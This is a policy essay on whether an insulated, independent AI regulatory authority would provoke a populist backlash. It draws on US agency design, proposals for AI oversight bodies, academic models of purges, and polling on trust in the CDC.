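# Populist backlash against expert agencies and the prospects of an insulated AI authority

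## What is an insulated agency, and who has proposed one for advanced AI?

An insulated agency is a public body that makes binding decisions under legal and practical arrangements that keep elected politicians from directing it day to day. Central banks are the best-known example. In the United States, the president nominates the Federal Reserve's governors, but neither the president nor Congress votes on interest rates. Since 2023, legislators, academics and campaigners have proposed such an agency for artificial intelligence, and the strongest versions would let it stop a company from building a system.

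Arguments about insulated agencies usually set technocracy against populism. Technocracy is government by people chosen for their expertise rather than elected. No democracy is run entirely this way, but an insulated agency is a technocratic part of an elected government. Populists see politics as a conflict between a virtuous people and a corrupt elite, and believe the people's will should prevail. They can be on the left or the right, and many don't object to expertise itself, only to giving unelected people the power to overrule the majority.

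An agency is captured when it falls under the control of those it should be independent of, who may be the companies it regulates or the ruling party. Protecting it from one can make it more vulnerable to the other. For example, an agency funded by fees from the firms it inspects has less to fear from a hostile Congress but more reason to keep those firms happy. Insulation is mainly a defence against the ruling party. Proponents of the backlash argument think this defence would backfire for an AI authority, because the public would stop accepting a body it could not control, and politicians would then seize or abolish it.

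### The devices of insulation

Fixed, staggered terms stop a new government from replacing an agency's whole leadership at once. The Federal Reserve's seven governors have fourteen-year terms, and one term ends every two years. A president can therefore count on only two vacancies in four years, though governors often leave early, which gives presidents more seats to fill.

A long term gives an official little independence if the president can dismiss them at will. Removal protection limits dismissal to grounds listed in law, typically inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, which exclude policy disagreements. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer fraud, had this protection by statute from 1914. The Supreme Court ended it in June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The Georgetown law professor Wilf-Townsend (2026) judges in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens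 the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* that the decision took the independent commission "off the table" for AI.

Party-balance rules limit how many seats one party may hold. At the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, no more than three of the five members may belong to the same party. The limit prevents a president from packing the commission with members of one party and gives it members who can publish dissents, but it does not force the president to fill the minority's seats.

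Congress can weaken an agency it dislikes by withholding money, without repealing any of the agency's statute, unless the agency has its own income. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises lenders, gets its budget from the Federal Reserve and so does not depend on the annual spending bills.

The least visible way to insulate an agency is to protect its staff. Managers can dismiss career civil servants only for cause, and those dismissed can appeal, so career staff stay in their jobs when the political appointees above them change. The president can fire the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at will, but career scientists do most of the reviewing of new drugs, and a politician who wanted a particular drug approved would have to overrule them on the record.

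All of these leave plenty of room for politics. Congress writes the agency's mandate and can abolish the agency, and courts review its orders. The president can also gain influence over an agency without changing its commissioners' terms, as happened with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Congress set up as an independent body in 1974. According to the AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence*, White House orders in 2025 gave the president's budget office oversight of the NRC's rulemaking and then required faster licensing.

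### Legitimacy, trust and legality

Legitimacy, in the sense that matters for the backlash argument, is the public's acceptance that a body has the right to decide, even among people who dislike the decision. Trust is the narrower expectation that the body will do its work honestly and well. A voter may trust the Federal Reserve's economists to forecast inflation and still think that an elected official should set interest rates. Another may have a low opinion of the local judge and still pay a fine the judge imposes. Pollsters mostly ask about trust or confidence, so their results are only indirect evidence of legitimacy.

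Legality is also separate from political support. An agency can have a sound statute but few defenders, and political support can help protect an agency whose independence courts won't enforce. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) writes that Congress probably can no longer give an AI commission enforceable removal protection, but a president could publicly promise to respect it. No court would enforce the promise, but Sunstein thinks it could still be important. It would be important to the extent that voters and legislators punished a president who broke it.

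### Why governments insulate agencies at all

The classic argument for an insulated agency is that it helps a government make credible promises. A government facing an election is tempted to cut interest rates now and leave the inflation for later. Businesses and unions know this, so they raise prices and wages in advance. If the government hands the decision to people who do not face the election, its promise of low inflation becomes believable. The same reasoning applies wherever private investment takes longer to pay off than a politician's term lasts. In June 2025 two former chairs of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity and gas, warned that partisan politics was making it harder to build a reliable grid (Anchondo 2025, *Former FERC chiefs say Trump's push for control risks regulatory instability*). They were defending an institution they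 had run, though one of them, Neil Chatterjee, is a Republican criticising a Republican White House.

For AI, the promise would be a limit on dangerous development. A government that announces one will face pressure to relax it whenever a rival country pulls ahead or a large employer complains. Developers who expect the government to relax the limit have little reason to spend money on complying.

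Expertise, the more familiar argument for insulating an agency, is weaker for AI than it sounds. Specialists who keep their posts across several governments accumulate knowledge that appointees lack, and they can report unwelcome results without losing their jobs. But Wilf-Townsend observes that federal agencies use civil-service pay scales and take years to write rules, while AI regulation requires scarce, expensive people and quick changes of direction. Protecting officials from removal solves neither problem, though independent funding may help with salaries.

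The remaining concern is favouritism, and Wilf-Townsend takes his examples from 2026. In late February the AI developer Anthropic refused certain contract terms with the Defense Department. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for foreign entities. A federal court blocked the designation. In mid-June, three days after Anthropic launched its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals anywhere. In practice, the company had to cut off access for everyone. Anthropic said the order did not detail the security concern behind it.

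Wilf-Townsend grants that the government had clear reasons to worry about the wide release of tools that could assist cyberattacks. But he is troubled that officials acted alone, without published standards, and apparently against one company when its competitors might have been in the same position. He also expects that if a handful of "national champions" come to dominate the industry, presidents will have stronger motives to trade lenient treatment for political help, and a company they once treated harshly may get unusual favours. So insulation can appeal to people who want tougher rules as well as to those who want less government interference. He acknowledges a drawback, though, because electoral accountability requires elected officials to oversee agencies somehow, and no design can remove politics from that oversight.

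### Proposals for an independent AI agency

The best-known American proposal is the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), which AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, dates to 7 September 2023 and lists as not enacted. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, sponsored it while leading the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. The one-page text published by Blumenthal's office would require companies to register with an "independent oversight body" if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a developer would have to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants and might share enforcement with state attorneys general. Wilf-Townsend notes that industry leaders repeatedly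 endorsed the idea before Congress that year.

It is hard to tell how independent the body would be. The senators included strong conflict-of-interest rules for its personnel, to guard against capture by the companies and the revolving door between regulator and industry. They called the body independent, but specified no terms of office, removal protection or source of funds to insulate it from the president.

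Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman whose California district includes part of Silicon Valley, made a similar call in a 2026 interview with the Bucks County Beacon. He said that the government regulates electricity through FERC, nuclear energy through the NRC and aviation through the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and that AI should also have an agency, with strict fines replacing the present voluntary arrangements. He argued that this would give the public confidence, just as he is willing to board a private airline's plane because he knows the rules are enforced. Congress created FERC and the NRC as multi-member commissions with removal protection, but the FAA has a single head and is part of the Department of Transportation. Air passengers seem to rely on the FAA anyway, which suggests that enforcement may do more for public confidence than insulation does. When the host raised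 nationalisation, Khanna said it made him nervous to have the federal government control everything "just in case you have Donald Trump controlling all of it".

Sunstein, who ran the White House's regulatory review office under Barack Obama, has proposed a more detailed design. He wants a five-member AI Regulatory Commission, because several members deliberate more than a single director does, and he thinks there is a good argument in principle for making it independent. The commission would write rules, demand reports from companies, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders against "imminent or catastrophic threats". He is unsure whether it should license developers or be funded by them. *A Framework for Federal AI Policy*, a document from a little-known group, proposes the most insulated agency of these. Like the Federal Reserve, the agency would have seven members with fourteen-year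 terms and would fund itself.

Some legislators would rather avoid a new regulator. In an opinion article, Representative Liccardo's office proposed that the government's existing testing centre judge whether developers meet its safety thresholds. Those that did would gain protection from state laws, and the centre would raise the thresholds as practice improved. Even for this lighter scheme, the article calls for firewalls against political influence, "particularly under this administration".

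### Product regulator or AGI authority

Most of these plans describe a product regulator, which checks products before or after they reach the public. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by Verma, Salha and other student fellows at Dartmouth College, draws the line between deployment and development most explicitly. It proposes an agency that would certify AI systems for deployment, much as the FDA approves medicines, and would leave companies and laboratories free to develop whatever they like. The agency is meant to be "independent within the government rather than independent of it". But members of its review board would serve only two to four years, so a single president could replace all of them, and a cabinet-style secretary would lead the agency.

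An AGI authority would act earlier. It is a hypothetical public body with power to license, halt or run the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most tasks. The campaign group ControlAI comes close to proposing one. It wants Congress to move the government's AI testing centre out of its parent department and make it an independent security and regulatory agency, as part of a framework for controlling the development of dangerous systems.

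A drug regulator can defend refusing a licence by pointing to trial results, but an AGI authority that halted a training run would be acting on a forecast. If the halt prevented a disaster, nobody could show that it had been necessary. Much of the authority's evidence would also be secret. After the June order against Anthropic, Wilf-Townsend writes, the public had to weigh the government's undisclosed evidence against a self-interested rebuttal from the company. Replacing Lutnick with a panel of experts would not by itself have changed that. Any president would probably also want to influence the authority's decisions, since military power and much of the economy may depend on them. Sunstein already suggests that his commission might have to consult the secretaries of defence and state in certain cases.

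### What exists at the end of 2026

The nearest thing the United States has to such an agency is the testing centre that Liccardo and ControlAI would build on. It opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the second half of 2026 it took the name now used on its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre evaluates models for risks such as cyberattack and biological or chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers, but it cannot license or halt anything. Its remit also includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which is an unusual task for a neutral evaluator.

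The centre's leadership answers to the Commerce Secretary, and it has almost none of the devices described above. In May 2026 it renegotiated its testing agreements to reflect the secretary's directives, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. One director was hired in April and lost the job within days. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over as acting head, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

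By November the centre still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the AP that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart.

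The UK AI Security Institute is also part of a government department, and it tests models but cannot block their release. The EU AI Office has enforcement powers over the general-purpose models that the EU's AI Act covers, but it is a unit of the European Commission, the EU's executive.

In June 2026, a House committee advanced a bill that would write the American centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A month later, Claims Journal (2026) reported that the White House was reviewing a different plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, for an independent regulator that would take industry input and report to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

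## Why might protecting experts from politicians provoke an attack on them?

The backlash argument draws on older work about central banks, the European Union and the American civil service. Applied to an AGI authority, it has six steps:

1. An AGI authority makes decisions with large and visible stakes. Halting a training run could wipe out billions of dollars of investment, while approving a system could cost many people their jobs.
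2. Insulation removes voters' usual means of changing those decisions. People who dislike a tax can vote for a party that promises to cut it. People who dislike an insulated authority's ruling can elect a new government and find the same officials in place.
3. Discontent therefore turns from the policy to the institution. If no election can change the ruling, critics start to ask why these officials have the power to make it.
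4. Politicians gain by attacking the authority. Its officials can't campaign in their own defence, and a candidate can promise to remove them without saying what policy would replace theirs.
5. In office, those politicians can abolish the authority, starve it of money or staff it with loyalists.
6. Capture of an AGI authority does more harm than capture of an ordinary agency. A ruling party that controlled it could license friendly companies, shut down the others and learn what every laboratory was building.

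Few people would dispute that the stakes are large or that a determined government can wreck an agency. It is less obvious that insulation turns people against an agency, or that the outcome is worse than having no insulation. An authority without insulation answers to the ruling party from its first day, as Commerce Secretary Lutnick did when he issued his order to Anthropic in June 2026. A backlash could still leave things worse, because a purge would drive out experts who would have kept their jobs through an ordinary change of government. An authority with its own income would also keep that income after its capture, so Congress could not use the budget to restrain the new management.

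### Why voters might blame the institution

In *Unelected Power*, Paul Tucker (2018), a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, observes that elections let people separate their feelings about the current government from those about the system of government. When a policy fails, they can vote out the politicians and keep the system. They can't vote out unelected officials, so those officials' failures slowly erode trust in the system itself.

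Tucker still supports insulating an agency, but only if the public broadly agrees on its purpose, politicians have trouble keeping their promises in that field, and the agency does not make big choices about basic values or about who gains and who loses. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, he cites environmental policy as a field where opinion is too divided. He also says expertise alone does not justify insulation, because experts could publish their advice and leave the decision to politicians.

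An AGI authority with a broad mandate would meet only the condition about promises. People disagree about whether to slow AI, race ahead or leave it alone, and the authority's rulings would affect jobs, fortunes and military power. A narrower mandate would do better, because hardly anyone would object to an authority whose task was to stop the release of systems that help people make biological weapons. Tucker adds that a specific objective leaves new appointees less room to change policy, which would also make it harder for a president to capture the authority by appointing loyalists.

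The political scientist Cas Mudde makes a historical version of this argument in a lecture about Europe. He argues that for decades mainstream politicians took contested matters out of elections by privatising services, giving decisions to expert bodies such as central banks, and telling voters there was no alternative. Mudde calls the result "undemocratic liberalism", and describes populism as an "illiberal democratic response" to it. One of his examples is the EU's banking union, which moved responsibility for banking policy from national governments to the European level. Governments approved some of its main mechanisms only months before the 2014 European elections, but did not make the banking union a campaign issue.

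Populists reply that everything is political. They think the people have a single will and that no institution may stand above it, so an institution protected from politicians becomes a natural target. Mudde even says that technocracy created populism. But he gives two other structural causes. Citizens have become better educated and less deferential while the political class has become more closed, and commercial media reward scandal and controversy. Both would cause trouble for experts even if ministers could overrule them. Part of his complaint is also the lack of public debate, which would apply less to an AGI authority created after an election fought over AI.

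In *Ruling the Void*, Peter Mair (2013) made a similar diagnosis of the distance between European parties and their voters. He saw a sign of the times in a 1997 article in which the economist Alan Blinder, who had helped run the Federal Reserve, suggested that independent experts should also make decisions on health and welfare. Mair thought democracy was losing its popular component. But he thought indifference mattered more than hostility, because many citizens had concluded that politicians were irrelevant to their lives. He also noted that indifference can turn into contempt. If he was right, an insulated authority might face no attack for years, but it would have few people ready to defend it when one came.

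Once a quarrel starts, compromise may be hard to reach. *Will vs. Reason* (Caramani, 2017) compares populism and technocracy with government by political parties, which assume that groups have different interests and that politics must settle between them. Populists and technocrats both believe in one general interest, which populists find in the will of the people and technocrats in rational analysis. Populists therefore see their opponents as corrupt, while technocrats see theirs as irrational. People trust populist leaders for being like them, but they trust experts for being different. So if an AGI authority answered its critics only by repeating the science, it would be treating their demand for a say as a misunderstanding. These are pure types, though. Real agencies hold hearings, publish their reasons and sometimes lose in court, and some leaders combine the two outlooks in a style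 known as technopopulism.

### How a purge can be rational

In *Drain the Swamp*, the economists Gratton and Lee (2023) built a mathematical model in which it can make sense for voters to support a purge of experienced officials, even though they will get worse services. A voter starts with a public official who is either experienced or a novice. Experienced officials run services better and can detect threats, but only the official knows whether she has detected one. She can order an emergency policy, such as sharp limits on economic activity. The policy harms her less than the voter because her job is secure, so she is tempted to order it on weaker grounds than the voter would accept. The voter can stop her only by replacing her with a novice.

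A very competent official has no reason to order an emergency policy without detecting a threat, so voters can safely leave her in place. An official who is too valuable to lose can ignore voters' wishes, an outcome Gratton and Lee call technocracy. When officials are neither that competent nor that valuable, and disagreement is strong, the model produces repeated purges. Voters dismiss some officials after learning that they acted without good cause. They also dismiss some who were serving them well, because they cannot tell which officials are doing so.

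In this model, protecting officials from dismissal can set off populist cycles in a democracy that was working well. Officials with less to fear stray further from what voters want, and voters then demand more drastic measures. If the country already has such cycles, protection makes successful purges rarer, but officials keep violating their mandate and voters keep trying to remove them.

The model closely resembles an AGI authority, which might halt a project because of a danger that outsiders could not check. But for halts to provoke the backlash, its officials would have to be more cautious than the public. If voters wanted AI slowed down more than the officials did, they would be angry about licences instead. Gratton and Lee find that the most reliable remedy is to recruit officials whose interests are closer to the average voter's. More openness helps when voters are dismissing honest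 officials by mistake.

Gabriele Gratton also worked with Jacob Edenhofer, a doctoral student at Oxford, on a model in which experts have no bias. In their article for ProMarket, they imagine 100 voters choosing between two policies. Policy A gives 60 of them a benefit of 11 each and the other 40 nothing. Policy B gives everyone 10. The majority prefers A, but experts trying to maximise total welfare would choose B, which produces 1,000 units of benefit against A's 660. A majority that fears losing the next election may hand the decision to experts as insurance, because they will still give its interests some weight if it becomes the minority. A later majority that feels more secure will want the power back.

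Gratton and Edenhofer expect cycles of delegation and attack when majorities have a moderate chance of staying in power and the same issue stays important. AI could easily be such an issue in the United States, with one government creating an authority and the next trying to dismantle it. Voters in this model want a different policy that the experts are blocking, but they need not resent experts as such. Both models show that the backlash argument is coherent, but neither shows how often real agencies are attacked in this way.

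### "Deep state", from Turkey to Washington

American politicians who want to attack protected officials already have a phrase for them, "deep state." It translates the Turkish *derin devlet*, which referred to a suspected network of military officers, intelligence agents and gangsters who used violence against people they considered enemies of the state. Some evidence for the suspicion emerged in November 1996, when a car carrying a senior police official, a fugitive ultranationalist gunman and a member of parliament crashed near the town of Susurluk.

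Mike Lofgren, a former Republican congressional aide, helped to popularise the phrase "deep state" in the United States with a 2014 essay. He applied it to the security agencies, their contractors and Wall Street, and denied that he was describing a secret conspiracy. After Donald Trump took office in 2017, he and his supporters used it mainly for career officials who they believed were obstructing him. Law & Liberty's *How Deep Is Your State?* recounts how some critics denied that a deep state existed, while others said that it did and praised it for resisting Trump. Those who praised it conceded much of what Trump was alleging. By then the phrase had a very different meaning from the one it had at the time of Susurluk, and could be used for a civil servant who had job protection and disliked the president.

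The political scientists Skowronek, Dearborn and King, in *Phantoms of a Beleaguered Republic*, pair the deep state with the "unitary executive", the theory that the Constitution gives the president control over everyone in the executive branch. They call the two ideas "phantom twins" because a president who insists on complete control provokes officials to resist, and their resistance seems to prove that the president needs more control. *Populism, the Deep State, and the Unitary Executive*, William Howell's review of the book, lists ways officials resisted Trump in his first term, such as quietly dropping his orders, leaking embarrassing information and going around established procedures to help his opponents.

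*A Response to the Readers of Phantoms* (Skowronek, Dearborn and King, 2021) defends "depth", the continuity and competence that career staff bring. It argues that earlier generations managed the tension between depth and presidential control through practical bargains. Until the 1970s, these bargains gave presidents a larger part in leading the country but made them share control of the administration with Congress. Later arrangements encouraged presidents to rely on a personal following, and the new system of choosing candidates let Trump take over a party from outside. Skowronek, Dearborn and King found plenty of evidence of officials subverting the president, but judged arbitrary presidential control to be the greater danger. They warn that the Constitution won't protect depth if Americans don't value it.

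This supports the idea that protection and attack can reinforce each other, but here the fight begins when officials resist a president, and voters may join in later or not at all. An AGI authority could hardly avoid such a fight, since saying no to presidents would be part of its job. Such conflict is the exception in government, however. *Are the Phantoms Real?* (Bernstein and Rodriguez, 2021) drew on interviews with civil servants and political appointees and found that agencies usually reconcile independence and responsiveness internally.

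### Do people with populist views reject experts?

Many people seem not to mind experts holding power. *People Haven't Had Enough of Experts*, by Eri Bertsou and Daniele Caramani, studied public opinion in nine European democracies. It measured support for expertise, elitism and hostility to politics, then sorted citizens into technocratic, populist and party-democratic groups. Technocratic attitudes were widespread. They were distinct from populist attitudes but overlapped with them in important ways, as one would expect if some people dislike politicians enough to welcome almost any alternative. Such people might like an AGI authority more because politicians were kept away from it. But it is easier to like experts in general than an expert who has just closed your employer's main project.

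Attitudes to public servants look less encouraging. Gratton and Lee combined large European surveys from 2017 to 2022 with expert ratings of political parties, and found that distrust of public servants was the most robust predictor of support for anti-elite populist parties. They stress that this is a correlation. Populist leaders may teach their supporters to distrust officials. The finding also does not distinguish insulated officials from those who answer to a minister.

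It is harder to establish whether delegating power to unelected bodies raises the populist vote. Michael Zürn argues in *How Nonmajoritarian Institutions Make Silent Majorities Vocal* that central banks, constitutional courts and international organisations helped to produce authoritarian populism by locking in liberal policies. He offers this political explanation because he finds the usual two, economic insecurity and cultural backlash, insufficient.

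Some rough comparisons give little support to the idea that protecting experts from politicians provokes attacks on them. Mudde calculates that populist parties in the EU and Britain gained an average of 4.7 percentage points during the Great Recession. The gain was only 0.1 points larger in the 16 countries that then used the euro, and so had handed monetary policy to the European Central Bank. The populist vote did not change in three of the five countries that took EU bailouts, whose terms unelected officials helped to set and supervise. Mudde suggests that the effect may come late, as it did in Spain. The euro comparison is also weak, because countries outside the euro had independent central banks too.

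Switzerland is a more awkward case, because its populist party has thrived among fairly contented voters. According to an article in the Australian magazine Inside Story, the Swiss People's Party won 25 to 30 per cent of the vote in six successive elections, even though the Swiss have unusually high trust in politicians and are satisfied with their democracy. Swiss voters can also overturn laws by referendum, so they have more control over policy than almost anyone. Populist parties were slow to appear in Belgium, Ireland, Portugal and Spain, where populist sentiment was more common. It seems that skilled politicians can build a movement on modest discontent, and that discontent can be widespread without producing one. The politicians' decision to attack therefore looks at least as important as the public mood.

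### Other reasons politicians attack agencies

Unlike other explanations, the backlash argument predicts that among agencies with similar missions and records, the more insulated ones will lose more public acceptance and suffer more attacks.

The simplest alternative explanation is party conflict. Howell points out that Republicans have nearly always been the ones invoking the unitary executive, and that the fiercest fights are over agencies with liberal missions, such as consumer protection, health care and the environment. On this view, a party attacks agencies whose work it opposes and spares those it likes, however insulated they are. Trump's first administration undermined the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Tucker classes as fully independent, but it also undermined the Environmental Protection Agency, which Tucker classes as an ordinary executive agency over which the president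 has daily influence.

Small-government ideology would produce a broader campaign against agencies, one that began before the present wave of populism. Bernstein and Rodriguez describe a decades-long attack by the conservative legal movement on the administrative state, and the unitary executive theory came into fashion under Ronald Reagan. Opponents of big government should want smaller, weaker agencies, and they have little reason to fill them with loyalists and use their powers. Gratton and Lee note that Reagan used "draining the swamp" to mean cutting waste, while populists use it to mean replacing officials. If a government captured an AGI authority and used its powers, dislike of regulation would therefore be an unlikely explanation.

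Howell blames populism for Trump's first-term attacks, but this only partly supports the backlash argument. He observes that populists also denounce Congress and the main parties, which voters can punish at every election, so electoral control evidently does not protect an institution from populist attack.

Poor performance may also bring an agency down. Gratton and Lee argue that declining quality in the Italian and American bureaucracies reduced trust and helped populists win. If so, attacks should follow visible failures, and a competent agency should be fairly safe even when voters cannot direct it. In *The Undemocratic Dilemma*, Yascha Mounk accepts that technocratic institutions breed distrust, but warns that abolishing them would make many people's lives worse and so weaken support for democracy in another way. Good results would protect an AGI authority less, because it could seldom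 prove that a halt had been necessary.

Industry opposition should depend more on profits than on public opinion. Companies would probably fight a rule that threatened their profits even if few voters had heard of the agency, using lobbying, lawsuits and influence over appointments. They might also prefer a weak regulator to none, since a federal licence can reassure customers and keep out competitors. But a company fighting an AGI authority would have good reason to use populist language. Speeches about unelected experts would then be poor evidence of whether voters were angry, and the campaign's timing and donors would be better evidence.

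## What happened to trust in US expert agencies after COVID-19?

The backlash argument depends on the assumption that the public can turn against expert officials. The clearest American example is the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which tracks outbreaks and recommends vaccines. But the CDC is not very insulated from politics. Its director answers to the health secretary, the president can dismiss both, and its main defence against political control has been job protection for its career staff. Polls about the CDC therefore show how people view a scientific agency that elected politicians can direct.

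### Two falls in trust

In early 2020, 85% of Americans, including 90% of Republicans, trusted the CDC for reliable information about the coronavirus, according to KFF (2026), a nonprofit that researches health policy. In January 2026, 47% of the 1,426 adults KFF surveyed had a "great deal" or "fair amount" of trust in the agency for reliable information about vaccines. Comparing the two figures probably exaggerates the fall, because the first question was about a new virus and the second was about a subject the parties had been fighting over for years. KFF pollsters Hamel and Kearney (2026) note in *Vaccine Attitudes and Trust* that the wording of the questions behind their CDC trend changes over time.

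Gallup has asked Americans to rate the CDC's performance since 2003, and its results show two separate falls. *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low* (Adkins, 2026) reports that 64% rated the agency excellent or good in 2019 and 40% in 2021. The figure then hardly moved until 2024, before dropping to 31% in 2025 and 26% in September 2026. The first fall came from Republicans, whose positive ratings went from 70% to 16%, and the second from Democrats, whose positive ratings went from 65% in 2024 to 20% in 2026. Only about 600 people answered the CDC question in 2026, so small changes within a party mean little, but both of these drops were large.

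The second fall also appears in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *One Year In* (2026), a poll of 2,205 adults conducted with the de Beaumont Foundation in March and April. Half trusted the CDC's health recommendations "somewhat" or "a great deal", down from 77% a year earlier. In polls from February 2022 to spring 2025, the figure had stayed between 74% and 78%. The question was about recommendations "to improve health in general", according to *Trust and 2024 Public Priorities for the CDC and State Health Departments*, which reports the 2023 survey.

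State and local health agencies kept more trust than the CDC. In 2025, trust was 80% for state agencies and 82% for local ones, only slightly above the CDC. A year later it was 66% and 70%, far above the CDC, so whatever caused the gap evidently happened during that year. The federal health secretary does not run state and local agencies, but they still lost 14 and 12 points, so some of the damage to the CDC seems to have spread to them.

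Measured trust depends heavily on the question asked. Within weeks of Gallup's 26% result, the Pew Research Center found that 47% of 5,062 adults viewed the CDC favourably and 39% unfavourably (Atske, 2026, *How Americans View Federal Agencies*). Someone can like an agency and still think it is doing a mediocre job. Following one pollster's question over time is therefore safer than comparing levels between pollsters.

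### A stable average can hide a reversal

In September 2023, 63% of adults trusted the CDC for vaccine information, according to TechTarget's account of KFF's polling. KFF's April 2025 poll found 59%, and it surveyed 1,380 adults, according to CIDRAP's *US poll finds shifting vaccine trust amid health agency overhauls*. Although overall trust changed little, Republican trust rose by 11 points and Democratic trust fell by 18. Between the two polls, Donald Trump returned to office and made Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a former anti-vaccine activist, health secretary.

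By spring 2025, Republicans had also become more likely than Democrats to trust the federal government as a whole. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that promotes the civil service, surveyed 800 adults that spring for *Trust in government remains low, with significant partisan shifts* (2025). It found that 33% trusted the federal government, up from 23% in 2024. Trust rose from 10% to 42% among Republicans and fell from 39% to 31% among Democrats. The Partnership notes that since the 1960s, trust in the government has consistently been higher among members of the president's party.

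| Poll and question | Period | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KFF: trust CDC on vaccines | Sept 2023 to April 2025 | 63% → 59% | 88% → 70% | 40% → 51% |
| KFF: same question | April 2025 to Jan 2026 | 59% → 47% | 70% → 55% | 51% → 43% |
| Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health: trust CDC health recommendations | Spring 2025 to spring 2026 | 77% → 50% | 92% → 34% | 63% → 67% |
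| Adkins, from Gallup: CDC doing an excellent or good job | 2024 to 2026 | 40% → 26% | 65% → 20% | 19% → 32% |
| Partnership for Public Service: trust the federal government | 2024 to 2025 | 23% → 33% | 39% → 31% | 10% → 42% |

By January 2026, Republican trust on vaccines had fallen most of the way back to its 2023 level, even though a Republican administration had been running the CDC for a year. Fortune (2026) reported a September 2026 poll in which about six in ten people in each party had little or no trust in the federal government on vaccine recommendations and safety.

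Kennedy had predicted that cutting the childhood vaccine schedule from 17 diseases to 11 would "rebuild trust in public health". KFF found that among people who had heard about the change, 53% trusted the health agencies less because of it and 14% trusted them more. About half of the Republicans in that group said it made no difference. At least on vaccines, putting a critic in charge lost the trust of Democrats without winning over Republicans.

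### What exactly do people distrust?

Distrust of the CDC could mean that people distrust experts, the agency's current leaders, or whoever they think is influencing it. A low overall trust score does not distinguish between these.

There is little sign that most Americans reject expertise. In mid-2026, KFF found that 86% trusted their own doctor for health information, including large majorities in both parties. At least eight in ten people in each party were confident that the polio and measles vaccines are safe for children. KFF also cites a Pew finding that 77% of Americans are confident that scientists act in the public's best interest, compared with 27% for elected officials. The National Weather Service, whose work is highly technical, had a 72% favourable rating in Atske's figures, though unlike an AGI authority, it does not give orders that cost people money.

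Views of whoever runs the agency explain the party reversals better. In *The Sad State of Trust in the CDC and FDA*, Altman, who heads KFF, suggests that many people now treat any poll question as a test of party loyalty. He points out that in April 2025 Republicans were as likely to trust Trump and Kennedy on vaccines as to trust a paediatrician.

Loyalty is probably only part of the explanation, because the CDC's conduct changed too. KFF describes a study of 82 CDC databases that the agency had updated at least monthly at the start of 2025. By the end of October, 38 of them had gone six months without an update, and nearly 90% of those were related to vaccines. This gave Democrats who had relied on the CDC's data a nonpartisan reason to trust the agency less. In the Harvard poll, 68% of adults agreed that leaders' personal beliefs had influenced the federal agencies' recommendations too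 much, and 60% that the agencies had made too many decisions without following standard processes.

Only a minority of people in either party think the agencies are independent. In KFF polls, the share with at least some confidence that federal health agencies act "without interference from outside interests" was 32% in April 2025, 37% in July 2025 and 34% in January 2026. When KFF asked about individual agencies in April 2026, the share was 40% for the CDC and 36% each for the FDA and the Environmental Protection Agency. These figures moved much less than trust in the CDC did.

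The phrase "outside interests" is ambiguous, so this result is not clear evidence that the public wants insulated agencies. A Republican thinking of drug companies and a Democrat thinking of the White House could give the same answer. In April 2025, 30% of adults thought the health agencies gave too much attention to the interests of drug companies, and 34% thought the same about the beliefs of the officials in charge. The first group might want stricter conflict-of-interest rules, and only the second has an obvious reason to want agencies protected from politicians. To find out whether people would trust an agency more if politicians could not direct it, researchers have to vary that feature in an experiment.

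### Did pandemic decisions cause the first fall?

The usual explanation for the collapse in Republicans' trust is that health officials handled the pandemic badly. In *Breaking Trust*, Harrison (2026) attributes part of the public's distrust to changing recommendations, confusing messages and political leaders who seemed to break their own rules. The review's timeline of these missteps makes the explanation plausible, but it cannot separate their effects from those of everything else that happened in 2020 and 2021.

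Some people do give these reasons themselves. In *Perceptions of adult Arkansans regarding trusted sources of information*, one participant complained of "the political skew and constant changing of information". But this participant blamed politics as well as the shifting guidance, and people don't always know why they stopped trusting something.

Gallup's ratings of other agencies offer a rough test of how far the pandemic explains the CDC's fall among Republicans. Between 2019 and 2021, Republican ratings of the CDC fell by 57 points, slightly more than in Adkins's figures, which count independents who lean Republican as Republicans. But Republican ratings also fell by 34 points for the CIA and 29 for the Secret Service, neither of which set pandemic rules for the public. The average fall among Republicans across all 13 agencies was 25 points, while Democrats became more positive about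 most of them. Gallup attributed the party differences largely to the change of president from Trump to Joe Biden.

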